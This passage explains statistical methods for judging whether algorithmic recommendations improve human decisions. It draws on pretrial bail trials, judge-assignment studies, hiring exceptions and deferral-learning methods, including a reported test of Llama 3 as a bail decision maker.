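| Judge sees the PSA? | Recommendation | Judge chose signature bond | Judge chose cash bail | Share given cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Signature bond | 510 | 89 | 15% |
| No | Cash bail | 195 | 149 | 43% |
| Yes | Signature bond | 543 | 70 | 11% |
| Yes | Cash bail | 162 | 173 | 52% |

The judge departed from the PSA's recommendation in 30.1% of cases without seeing the PSA and in 24.5% after seeing it. Seeing the PSA therefore increased agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. In their supplement, Ben-Michael and colleagues find this increase mainly among white people and men.

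Seeing the PSA led the judge to set cash bail more often where the PSA recommended it and less often where it didn't. These changes almost cancelled out, so the overall share of people given cash bail rose only from 25.2% to 25.6%. With so little change in the total, seeing the PSA could improve decisions only by shifting cash bail towards people who would otherwise have offended.

### No sign of better decisions

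Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in wrong decisions, false negatives or false positives, either overall or for men, women, white people or non-white people. They describe the misclassification rate (the risk at ℓ = 1) as "unchanged", which is a stronger claim than the data support. The estimate from Shin's replication code, quoted earlier, is an increase of 0.042, with a 95% interval from −0.028 to 0.112. The PSA therefore probably did not prevent more than about three wrong decisions per 100 cases, but it could have prevented one or two, had no effect or caused as many as eleven.

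Combined with the change in the bail rate, that estimate implies about 1.9 more false negatives and 2.3 more false positives per 100 cases. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the judge moved cash bail from people who would have offended to people who wouldn't have. But chance could easily produce a difference of this size, so it is weak evidence of harm.

In the supplement, Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested whether the judge overrode the right recommendations. In the 679 cases with a cash bail recommendation, the judge released 57% of people when the PSA was withheld and 48% when it was shown. Most of that drop would have come from people who went on to offend if the PSA had helped the judge identify who was dangerous, but it would have included many people who didn't if the judge had simply become harsher. The researchers compared the change in true negatives with the change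 in false negatives and found no significant evidence that the judge overrode correctly. A similar comparison for signature bond recommendations, using true and false positives, had the same result.

This does not show that the judge overrode badly, because each comparison uses only part of the sample. If the scores vary as much among the 679 cases as in the whole trial, a difference would have to reach about 12 percentage points to be statistically significant.

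### The PSA without the judge

Following every PSA recommendation would impose cash bail on 36% of people, compared with 25% when the judge decided alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would produce significantly more false positives than the judge alone, both overall and among non-white people and men. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant. The results were similar when they compared the PSA alone with the judge who had seen it.

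The paper's summary is that PSA-alone decisions are less accurate than human ones. The data support this for false positives. They also support it for all wrong decisions together at ℓ = 1 among non-white people, but not in the sample as a whole.

The tests at different loss ratios show the same limit. Overall, the judge alone does significantly better than the PSA alone only from ℓ = 1.78 upwards. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe this as the range where the loss from a false positive is "about the same as or greater than" the loss from a false negative, but 1.78 is closer to twice the loss. At that ratio, cash bail is justified only if the chance of a new crime is above 64%. For a threshold of 50%, the comparison is inconclusive.

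The preprint gives the corresponding thresholds for the other two outcomes:

| Outcome | Share of cases | Judge alone does better from |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 18% | ℓ = 1.63 |
| New crime | 25% | ℓ = 1.78 |
| New violent crime | 5% | ℓ = 0.35 |

The threshold for violent crime is probably so low because violent crime is rare. Few of the extra people given cash bail would have committed a violent crime, so almost all of them are false positives. In the preprint's introduction, Ben-Michael and colleagues also claim a significantly higher misclassification rate for missed court dates. That can't be right if the threshold is 1.63, because the misclassification rate uses ℓ = 1.

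In the tests, the PSA alone was not significantly better than the judge at any ℓ. When the outcome is a new crime, the comparison with the judge alone is ambiguous throughout for white people and for women.

### The learned rules

Ben-Michael and colleagues searched for the best provision rule and the best follow rule among monotone tables of the three PSA scores, with ℓ = 1 and a new crime as the outcome. The two rules are similar. They call for showing or following the recommendation only when the violence flag is 1 and the other two scores are relatively high. The published grid for flagged people contains 303 cases (16% of the sample), and the rules select only some of its cells.

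The estimated gains are small. The provision rule reduces the rate of wrong decisions by 0.0101, or about one per 100 cases, compared with never showing the PSA. The follow rule reduces it by 0.0035 in the worst case, compared with leaving every decision to the judge.

Even these numbers are probably too favourable. The supplement's table lists the lowest value the search found, calculated from the same 1,891 cases used for the search. It gives no confidence intervals or results from held-out cases. Because the search could always choose "never show", its result could not have been worse than that option.

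We can roughly estimate how much of the 0.0101 might be noise. Suppose the PSA had no effect on errors in any case, and an analyst split the cases into equal groups by a six-level score, then picked the best cut-off for showing the recommendation. With a standard error of 0.036 for the whole sample, the chosen cut-off would appear to reduce wrong decisions by about 0.021 on average. That is about twice the published gain, even though this search covers far fewer rules.

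Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched the *decreasing* tables, in which a higher score can only turn "show" into "don't show". The best of these had an estimated gain of 0.0085. The data therefore give little basis for choosing between showing the PSA only for the highest scores and showing it only for the lowest.

The follow rule is based on data from very few people. At such high scores the recommendation is presumably always cash bail, so the file contains every outcome needed to evaluate the rule. In that case, a gain of 0.0035 means that about three more people offended than didn't among those the judge released in the selected cells of the unshown half. For decreasing tables, the best follow rule was never to follow the PSA.

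### What if nobody got cash bail?

The bounds also apply to a rule that gives everyone a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that this rule does better than the judge alone when a false positive is at least roughly twice as bad as a false negative. For non-white people, the threshold is ℓ = 1.87, where ℓ is the loss from a false positive divided by the loss from a false negative. The judge does better for them only when ℓ is 0.092 or below, which means a false negative is at least about eleven times as bad as a false positive. The results for men are similar.

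The comparison depends on how many of the people given cash bail would have offended if released on a signature bond. A threshold of 2 means that this share could be as high as two thirds, allowing for sampling error. For non-white people, the two thresholds imply a share between about 8% and 65%. If the true share is 40%, releasing everyone is better when ℓ is 0.67 or higher, but the data can't establish that.

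The judge clearly does better than the PSA once ℓ reaches 1.78, but releasing everyone clearly does better than the judge once ℓ reaches about 2. This complicates the argument for judges over algorithms, because most people who care enough about unnecessary cash bail to prefer the judge to the PSA should, on this evidence, prefer to abolish cash bail. The case for releasing everyone is stronger still if cash bail often fails to prevent crime, a possibility that scoring by Y(0) ignores.

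### Llama 3 as the decision maker

Ben-Michael and colleagues also used the bounds to evaluate Llama 3, an open-source large language model that Meta released in 2024. They prompted the model to act as a Dane County judge, gave it 12 characteristics of the arrested person, taken from the PSA's inputs, and asked for a 0 or a 1 with an explanation. They used settings that always produce the same answer to the same prompt.

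Llama 3 was harsher than the judge. It produced significantly more false positives in the whole sample and in every subgroup. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant. According to the supplement, Llama 3 also made more wrong decisions overall.

This result covers only one old model and one prompt. The paper doesn't give the model's size or version. The prompt said to choose release if the risk of unnecessary incarceration was "too high" and cash bail if the risks of missed court dates, new crime or violent crime were "too high", but it didn't define "too high". A prompt that stated how many times worse one kind of error was than the other, or mentioned that the local judge sets cash bail in a quarter of cases, might have produced very different decisions. The model also had less information than the judge.

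Llama 3 was still the only language model in Imai's February 2026 talk. Testing a newer one takes little work, because the data are public and the analyst only needs its decision in each of the 1,891 cases. But the public data, including the outcomes, may have been in the newer model's training set. Even a much better model could base its decisions only on those 12 characteristics of each person.

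### An inconclusive test in Pennsylvania

In the supplement, Ben-Michael and colleagues also reanalysed an online experiment about people sentenced in Pennsylvania. The original researchers had trained a risk tool to predict rearrest within three years and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to make the same prediction with or without the tool's advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judges' actual incarceration decisions with the predictions of the tool, the workers without its advice, and the workers with it. The comparison with the tool covers 3,521 sentenced people, and the comparisons with the workers cover 1,022 of them.

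Every range of possible differences included zero, so none of the three was clearly better or worse than the judges. There were hints that the workers made more false positives and fewer false negatives.

The ranges are so wide partly because no judge saw the tool's prediction, which leaves no cases decided with the prediction to compare with those decided without it. The tool was also more lenient than the judges. In 27% of cases, it predicted no rearrest for someone the judge incarcerated, and these are the disagreements whose baseline outcomes are missing. At ℓ = 1, the range for the tool is therefore about 0.53 wide before sampling error, compared with at most about 0.15 in Dane County.

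Predicting whether a defendant had been rearrested, as the workers did, is also different from deciding whether to send them to prison. A worker might expect a defendant to be rearrested for shoplifting and still oppose incarceration.

(Anyone using the supplement's tables should note that the columns for 0 and 1 in the table of outcomes are the wrong way round. As printed, 32% of the people the tool expected to be rearrested were rearrested, against 65% of the others. The table of agreement has the correct labels.)

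### How far the results extend

Some of the Dane County findings depend on local choices. The PSA alone is harsh partly because of the county's formula for turning scores into recommendations, so the trial doesn't show that the scores predict badly. Cash bail also differs between states. Wisconsin has no bail bond companies, so an arrested person can't pay one a fee to put up the money.

Reducing each decision to yes or no hides some of the PSA's possible effects. If the judge sets bail at $500 instead of $5,000 because of the PSA, the analysis records no change, although the difference could decide whether someone goes home. Imai and colleagues also explain that the judge had to consider both missed court dates and new crimes under the law, along with factors such as ties to the community. An analysis of one outcome at a time can't show whether the judge balanced these considerations well.

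The analysis also leaves out people's later arrests in the study period. The PSA could be more useful in those cases, or less.

Dane County was one site in a series of PSA trials with similar designs. The Utah trial described by Imai and colleagues covered four counties and randomised people instead of cases, so someone arrested twice stayed in the same condition. Judges there worked from files alone and decided on release at the same time as they decided whether the arrest had been justified. The files contained the charges, the police affidavit and any criminal history the judge chose to look up online. A printed summary of someone's record might matter more to these judges than to those in Dane County, who could question a defence lawyer in person.

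## Working with data in which the AI recommendation was never randomly shown

A court that has used an algorithm for years may have a record of every recommendation, decision and outcome, but no cases in which it withheld the recommendation at random. An organisation considering buying an algorithm may have only its staff's past decisions and their outcomes. Each is missing one of the two conditions, so it usually cannot compare people's decisions with and without the recommendation. Both can still compare their staff's decisions with those of the AI alone.

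The bounds on the AI-alone system need data from only one condition. If the invented court had always shown the judge the recommendation, the shown half of the table would put the AI's risk minus the judge's between −0.053 + 0.057ℓ and −0.003 + 0.107ℓ. Both halves together gave the same range because the shown half already had the tighter limits.

A court that had never shown the recommendation would have only the wider range from the half of the data in which it was not shown, −0.046 to 0.154 at ℓ = 1. To narrow that range, the court would need a different source of variation or stronger assumptions.

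### Judges of differing strictness

Many courts assign cases to judges in rotation. If the rotation is unrelated to the cases, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so the lenient judges' records include outcomes for the kind of defendant a strict judge would have detained. Economists call the assigned judge an *instrument*, meaning something that changes the decision but affects the outcome only through that decision.

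Suppose three judges each see 1,000 people:

| Judge | Released | Offended after release | Share of those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 700 | 84 | 12% |
| Middling | 800 | 104 | 13% |
| Lenient | 900 | 126 | 14% |

A straight line through the three shares reaches 15% at a release rate of 100%, so an estimated 150 of every 1,000 people would offend if the court released everyone. From the lenient judge's file alone, we can only tell that the number is between 126 and 226, because we don't know how many of the 100 people she detained would have offended. The estimate of 150 depends on the assumption that the pattern continues up to a release rate of 100%.

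That assumption can fail if more lenient judges are also more skilled. Suppose the lenient judge is also unusually good at spotting risk, so only 108 of the people she releases offend (12%). The best-fitting line is now flat and reaches only 12.3%, even though the people are the same.

The usual way to analyse such data assumes *monotonicity*, meaning that a more lenient judge would release anyone a stricter judge would release. This rules out judges disagreeing about who is more dangerous. Extrapolating the line doesn't require monotonicity, but it requires the average relationship between release rates and offending to hold up to a release rate of 100%.

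### Do judges' overrides beat the algorithm?

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) used this approach to evaluate judges' overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city. The data cover 37,855 bail cases from October 2016 to March 2020 and 62 judges, who worked rotating shifts. In every case the judge received a report with two risk scores, one for missed court dates and one for new crime, and a recommendation to release or detain. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

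The outcome, which the researchers call misconduct, was a missed court date or a new arrest. They counted people who couldn't pay their bail as detained, so "detained" here covers fewer people than "given cash bail" in Dane County.

A judge may override the algorithm because she thinks it misjudges someone or because she wants to release more people in general. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm *at her own release rate*:

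1. Pick a cut-off on the risk score and take everyone at or below it.
2. For that group, calculate each judge's release rate and the misconduct rate among those she released. Fit a line and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates the misconduct rate if the court released exactly the people below the cut-off.
3. Repeat for other cut-offs and join the results, which gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate from just under 70% to 100%.
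4. Compare each judge's misconduct rate with the algorithm's at the same release rate, then adjust for sampling error.

The comparison avoids the choice of ℓ. Let R be the shared release rate and M the misconduct rate among people released. The judge makes R × (M_judge − M_AI) more false negatives than the algorithm. Because both release the same number of people, each extra false negative means one fewer true negative and so one extra false positive. The difference in risk is

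(1 + ℓ) × R × (M_judge − M_AI)

and its sign is the same at every ℓ.

On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's (standard error 0.5 points). At the overall release rate of 83%, that is roughly two more false negatives and two more false positives per 100 cases. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error 6.1 points) and that 69% did worse than releasing people at random (standard error 14.1 points).

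The comparison with random release is the less certain of the two. It depends on the estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, compared with 15.9% of those the judges did release. If both figures were exact, the rate among defendants the judges detained would be only about 9%. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. If the true figure were 15.7%, the rate among detained defendants would be about 15%, close to the rate among those released.

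The comparison with the algorithm held up better under other assumptions. When the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge, and allowed for the best and worst cases beyond that, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Without the judge assignment, this share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The result was similar when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost, so it doesn't seem to come from judges caring more about serious crime than about missed court dates.

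The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Performance persisted across cases. A judge whose estimated gap was one point larger in the first half of her cases had a gap 0.69 points larger in the second half. Good judges were no more experienced than the others and overrode the algorithm about as often. Judges who had worked in law enforcement were 25 points less likely to be in the high-skill group, and no other characteristic predicted performance.

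High-skill and low-skill judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Low-skill judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they rated race as more important than high-skill judges did, and mental health, substance abuse and financial resources as less important. The estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the high-skill judges reliably, so a court could not rely on them to let only those judges override the algorithm.

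The choice of cut-off may explain why these results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the PSA alone made more false positives than the judge. The Dane County analysis used the PSA's recommendations unchanged, and they called for cash bail for 36% of people, while the judge required it for 25%. Angelova and colleagues moved the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge. An algorithm can rank people better than a judge does and still have a cut-off that is too strict. The city's data also do not show how its judges would have decided without the algorithm, since they always had it.

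### Hiring managers who make exceptions

Many organisations don't assign cases at random, but their decision makers still differ in how often they override recommendations. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. With the test in place, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants.

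A manager makes an *exception* for each better-rated applicant who goes unhired when they hire someone with a lower rating. To compare managers fairly, Hoffman and colleagues divide the number of exceptions by the largest number possible in the same pool. For example, if a manager fills three jobs from a pool of five green, three yellow and two red applicants by hiring two greens and one yellow, the yellow hire counts as three exceptions because three greens go unhired. The maximum is 19, from hiring two reds and a yellow, so the exception rate is 3/19, or 16%. The average rate across pools was 22%.

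Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, a one-standard-deviation higher exception rate was associated with about 6% shorter job tenures among their hires. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test didn't measure, those who made more exceptions should have had better hires.

The test was introduced in stages, so hiring with it can also be compared with hiring without it, under the usual kind of assumption for a staged rollout. Workers hired with the test stayed about 26% longer at locations with an average exception rate, but only about 9% longer at locations where that rate was one standard deviation above average.

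Nothing in Hoffman and colleagues' data was randomly assigned. A manager may make more exceptions because her green applicants are weak that month or because they turned her down. Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after every green one had declined looks like an exception. Their results held when they kept only pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where it is less likely that every green applicant declined.

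Another check used applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. They stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could easily be chance. Exceptions also didn't seem to lead to better work. In the quarter of hires with data on output per hour, managers who made more exceptions had no detectable advantage.

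The study measures how long hired people stayed. It has no outcomes for people the managers rejected, except for the passed-over group, so it can't estimate how well the test would do alone. But it gives a strong reason to look closely at managers who override unusually often, and it requires only data that many firms already have.

### Training an AI and a router together

The studies of judges and managers evaluate an existing algorithm. An organisation with no algorithm can use its records to train one, along with a *router* that assigns each case to the AI or a person. Researchers call this *deferral learning*. The router resembles a follow rule, except that the AI's decisions aren't fixed in advance.

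Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, give each past case a reward r for what happened after the person's choice, such as 1 if a patient recovered. The method then looks for the router and the AI policy that maximise the average of

d(x) × {r − C(x)} + {1 − d(x)} × {π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)} × r

Here d(x) is the probability of sending a case with features x to the person, and C(x) is the cost of the person's time. The action the person took is a, which the person chooses with probability π₀(a | x) and the AI would choose with probability π(a | x). So π₀ is also a propensity, but for the person's choice rather than for being shown a recommendation.

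Suppose a doctor sees 100 patients who look the same on paper. She treats 80, of whom 60 recover, and leaves 20 untreated, of whom 5 recover. Her average reward is 0.65. To evaluate an AI that treats everyone, the formula uses only the treated patients and gives each a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. The AI's estimated reward is 60 × 1.25 / 100 = 0.75, so the router sends these patients to the AI, even if the doctor's time costs nothing.

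The reward depends only on the action taken and the outcome that followed, so this approach doesn't need the missing baseline outcomes. However, it can't count false positives. If unnecessary treatment matters, the reward has to include a penalty for every treatment, necessary or not.

Gao and colleagues describe two ways to train the system. The two-stage version trains the AI to do well on all cases, then trains the router. The joint version trains both at once, so the AI can specialise in the cases the person doesn't handle well. Joint training helps most when the AI model is too simple to do well everywhere. They report that, in tests with real and synthetic human decisions, the combined system did better than either the person or the AI alone.

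The method assumes that the person's choices are unrelated to the potential rewards among cases with the same recorded features, and that the person sometimes takes each action in every type of case. If the doctor always treats some type of patient, the formula in effect assigns a reward of zero to leaving those patients untreated. For yes-or-no actions and rewards, Gao and colleagues suggest assuming that an action the expert never takes in some type of case would have turned out badly. This is sensible if she avoids the action because she knows it works badly, but if she avoids it out of bad habit, the method would preserve that habit.

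The assumption about the person's choices is the bigger worry. Suppose the doctor left 20 patients untreated because they told her about past reactions to the drug, and only 2 of them would have recovered with it. Treating everyone would then cure 62 patients instead of 75, which is fewer than the doctor's 65, but the router would still send all the patients to the AI.

### Putting a limit on hidden confounding

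In the clinic example, the patients' past reactions to the drug are a *hidden confounder*, something that affected both the choice and the outcome but isn't in the file. Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, allow for such confounders up to a chosen strength. They use the *marginal sensitivity model*, which assumes that

1/Γ ≤ (true odds of the person's choice) / (odds predicted from recorded features) ≤ Γ

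The true odds may depend on how the patient would respond. With Γ = 1 there is no hidden confounding, and with Γ = 2 the hidden information can at most double or halve the odds.

This limits how wrong each weight can be. If the predicted weight is w, the true one lies between 1 + (w − 1)/Γ and 1 + (w − 1)Γ. The method then finds the weights in this range that make the AI look worst, and trains the AI and the router against them. For the doctor's patients, the worst case gives the lowest weight to the 60 treated patients who recovered and the highest to the 20 who didn't:

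| Γ | Weight if recovered | Weight if not | Worst-case recovery if the AI treats everyone | Who should decide (doctor: 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | AI |
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.50 | 0.69 | AI |
| 3 | 1.08 | 1.75 | 0.65 | Tie |
| 4 | 1.06 | 2.00 | 0.61 | Doctor |

The AI looks better unless hidden information could change the odds of treatment by a factor of more than three. In the drug-reaction example, the doctor treated 60 of the 62 patients who would have recovered with the drug. Those odds are 30 to 1, compared with a predicted 4 to 1, so the true Γ is 7.5. An analyst who assumed Γ = 2 would still have wrongly chosen the AI.

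Gao and Yin give an example with one type of case. Half of the people do better with treatment and half do better without it, and a human expert picks the right action 80% of the time. Scores are losses, so lower is better. Treating everyone appears to score −1.6, compared with the expert's −1.2, but its true score is −1.0. With Γ = 4, the correct value for this example, the worst-case score for treating everyone is −1.0, so the method leaves the decisions to the expert.

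An analyst can get a rough idea of Γ from the recorded features. For example, if leaving the patient's age out of the model never changes the predicted odds of treatment by more than a factor of two, then a hidden factor about as important as age would correspond to Γ = 2. But the hidden factors could be stronger than the recorded ones, because experts are often valuable for noticing something important that isn't in the file.

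### CARED

Ghoummaid and Shalit, in *When to Act and When to Ask*, use the same sensitivity model in a different way. Their method, CARED (Causal Action Recommendation with Expert Deferral), doesn't reweight past cases to resemble the AI's choices. It first estimates a lower and an upper bound on the average outcome of each action for each type of case, and then turns the bounds into costs. With higher outcomes better, the costs for a past case are:

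- **AI takes action a:** the upper bound for the other action minus the lower bound for a.
- **Defer to the expert:** the lower bound for the action she *didn't* take minus the outcome that followed the one she did.

Suppose the average outcome is between 0.4 and 0.8 with treatment and between 0.3 and 0.6 without. Treating has a loss of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and not treating has a loss of 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the expert treated a patient who recovered, deferring has the lowest loss, 0.3 − 1 = −0.7. If the patient didn't recover, deferring has a loss of 0.3, so treating has the lowest loss. A classifier with three possible answers (treat, don't treat, defer) learns from these losses across all past cases, so it tends to defer in the types of case where the expert's decisions turned out well.

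The deferral cost favors the expert, because it compares her result with the worst-case estimate for the alternative. Ghoummaid and Shalit offer a version that uses the upper bound instead and defers less often.

For each past case, the lowest-cost option provably does at least as well as both the expert and a simpler rule that defers whenever the bounds don't settle which action is better. But the proof requires the bounds to contain the outcomes of that individual case, not just the average for its type. If the outcome is yes or no, each individual result is 0 or 1, so bounds of 0.4 and 0.8 can't contain it. The lowest-cost option also depends on how the case turned out, and that information isn't available when a router has to decide. The theorem therefore gives more support for the design of the costs than for how well a deployed system will perform.

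All the experiments used simulated outcomes. One repeated a design by Gao and Yin, with 2,000 training cases in each of ten trials. CARED beat the simulated expert at every assumed level of hidden confounding, while Gao and Yin's method beat the expert only when the assumed level was close to the true one. The hidden confounder in this simulation was which action was better for each case, so the expert had unusually useful private information.

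The other experiment used real features from a study of premature infants, but simulated their outcomes and hid one feature. The simulated expert always chose correctly when the mother had worked during pregnancy, as she had in 59% of cases. CARED performed best when it deferred about 60% of cases, which suggests that it had learned where the expert was reliable. Real experts' strengths probably don't correspond so closely to a recorded feature.

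Both methods that allow for hidden confounding assume that the expert will handle deferred cases the same way she handled cases in the data. Ghoummaid and Shalit acknowledge that introducing the system might change her behaviour. If she also saw the AI's advice while the data were being collected, the router is choosing between the AI and an expert who has seen that advice. A court that stopped showing her the advice would then get different decisions.

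### When a formula fixes every recommendation

Some organisations want to change the algorithm's formula but leave the decisions to a person. Suppose a county's algorithm has always recommended release for scores of 1 to 3 and cash bail for scores of 4 to 6, and the county is considering a different cutoff. No judge there has seen a release recommendation for someone with a score of 4, so overlap fails.

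*Safe policy learning* handles missing average losses by assuming a limit on how fast the average loss can change with the score. Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and Jiang developed it in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) and applied it to pre-trial risk scores. For example, the analyst assumes that moving up one point on the score changes the average loss under a given recommendation by at most 0.05. This gives a range for each missing average, and the method then picks the formula with the best worst case relative to the current formula.

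In the table, the loss might be 1 for each new offence plus a fixed charge for each cash bail:

| Score | Current recommendation | Average loss now | Possible loss with a release recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Release | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 4 | Cash bail | 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| 5 | Cash bail | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| 6 | Cash bail | 0.28 | 0.03 to 0.33 |

The county should recommend release at a score of 4, because even in the worst case the loss would be lower than it is now. It should keep its current recommendations at scores of 5 and 6, where a change could do harm. The ranges widen as the new formula differs more from the old one, so the method tends to make small changes near the existing cutoff.

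The result depends on the limit of 0.05. With a limit of 0.10, the loss at a score of 4 could be as high as 0.28, and the county would change nothing. The analyst can see how quickly the loss under a release recommendation rises between scores of 1 and 3, but can't tell from the data whether it rises faster above 3.

### Using overrides to fill the gap

Judges don't always do what the formula recommends, and their overrides contain information about the missing cases. Angela Zhou uses this in *Optimal and Fair Encouragement Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2023), which treats a recommendation as encouragement that people may or may not act on. The approach splits the expected loss of recommendation a into how the judge responds and what happens next:

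Pr(D = 0 | a, x) × (loss after release) + Pr(D = 1 | a, x) × (loss after cash bail)

If the recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision, neither of the two losses depends on what the formula recommended. The analyst can estimate them from any case with features x, provided that judges sometimes make each decision. The only unknown is how the judge would respond to the new recommendation, and the analyst can put bounds on that response.

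Suppose judges set cash bail for half of the people with a score of 4, and the average loss is 0.20 for those released and 0.32 for those given cash bail. The current average loss is then 0.26. A release recommendation would presumably not make judges set cash bail more often, so the new share given cash bail would be between 0 and 50%, and the average loss would be between 0.20 and 0.26. The change therefore can't increase the average loss, and we can conclude this without assuming the limit of 0.05 per point.

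Unlike the main method, this approach needs the judges' decisions to be unconfounded. If the judges released the safer half of defendants, the people given cash bail might have an average loss of 0.40 if released. Releasing everyone would then produce an average loss of 0.30, which is worse than under the current formula.

Cases near the cutoff where the recommendation changes can help estimate how judges respond to it. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the release rate dropped by almost 14 points where the recommendation changed from release to detention. The score on the judge's report also rose from 5 to 6 there, so some of the drop may be a response to the score. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions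 by 30–40% in marginal cases.

Zhou's approach also assumes that judges will respond to future recommendations as they did to past ones. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote, but soon returned to their usual behavior. Misconduct rates hardly changed. An analyst with data from an election season would overestimate how closely judges follow the recommendations at other times.

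### Choosing a method

| Available data | Method | What it can estimate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation shown in some cases, but not at random | Doubly robust scores with an estimated propensity | Effect of showing the recommendation; bounds on the AI alone | Showing it was as good as random, given recorded features |
| Recommendation always shown, or never shown | Bounds from disagreements | Range for the AI alone against the person | None about how the person decides |
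| Many decision makers, with cases assigned by rota | Extrapolation across release rates (Angelova and colleagues) | The algorithm against each decision maker at the same release rate | The trend continues to a release rate of 100% |
| Decision makers who override at different rates, without random assignment | Comparison of exception rates (Hoffman and colleagues) | Whether frequent overriders get worse results | Their cases are similar in ways the file doesn't record |
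| Past decisions and results, with detailed features | Deferral learning (Gao and colleagues) | An AI policy and a router | No hidden confounding, and the person sometimes takes each action |
| The same, but the person knew things that aren't in the file | Deferral learning with a sensitivity model (Gao and Yin, or CARED) | A more cautious AI policy and router | Hidden confounding is no stronger than the chosen limit |
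| Recommendations fixed by a formula | Safe policy learning | Changes to the formula that are safe in the worst case | A limit on how fast the loss changes between scores |
| Recommendations fixed by a formula, with frequent overrides | Zhou's encouragement approach | The value of a new formula, or a range for it | No hidden confounding of decisions, and stable responses to recommendations |
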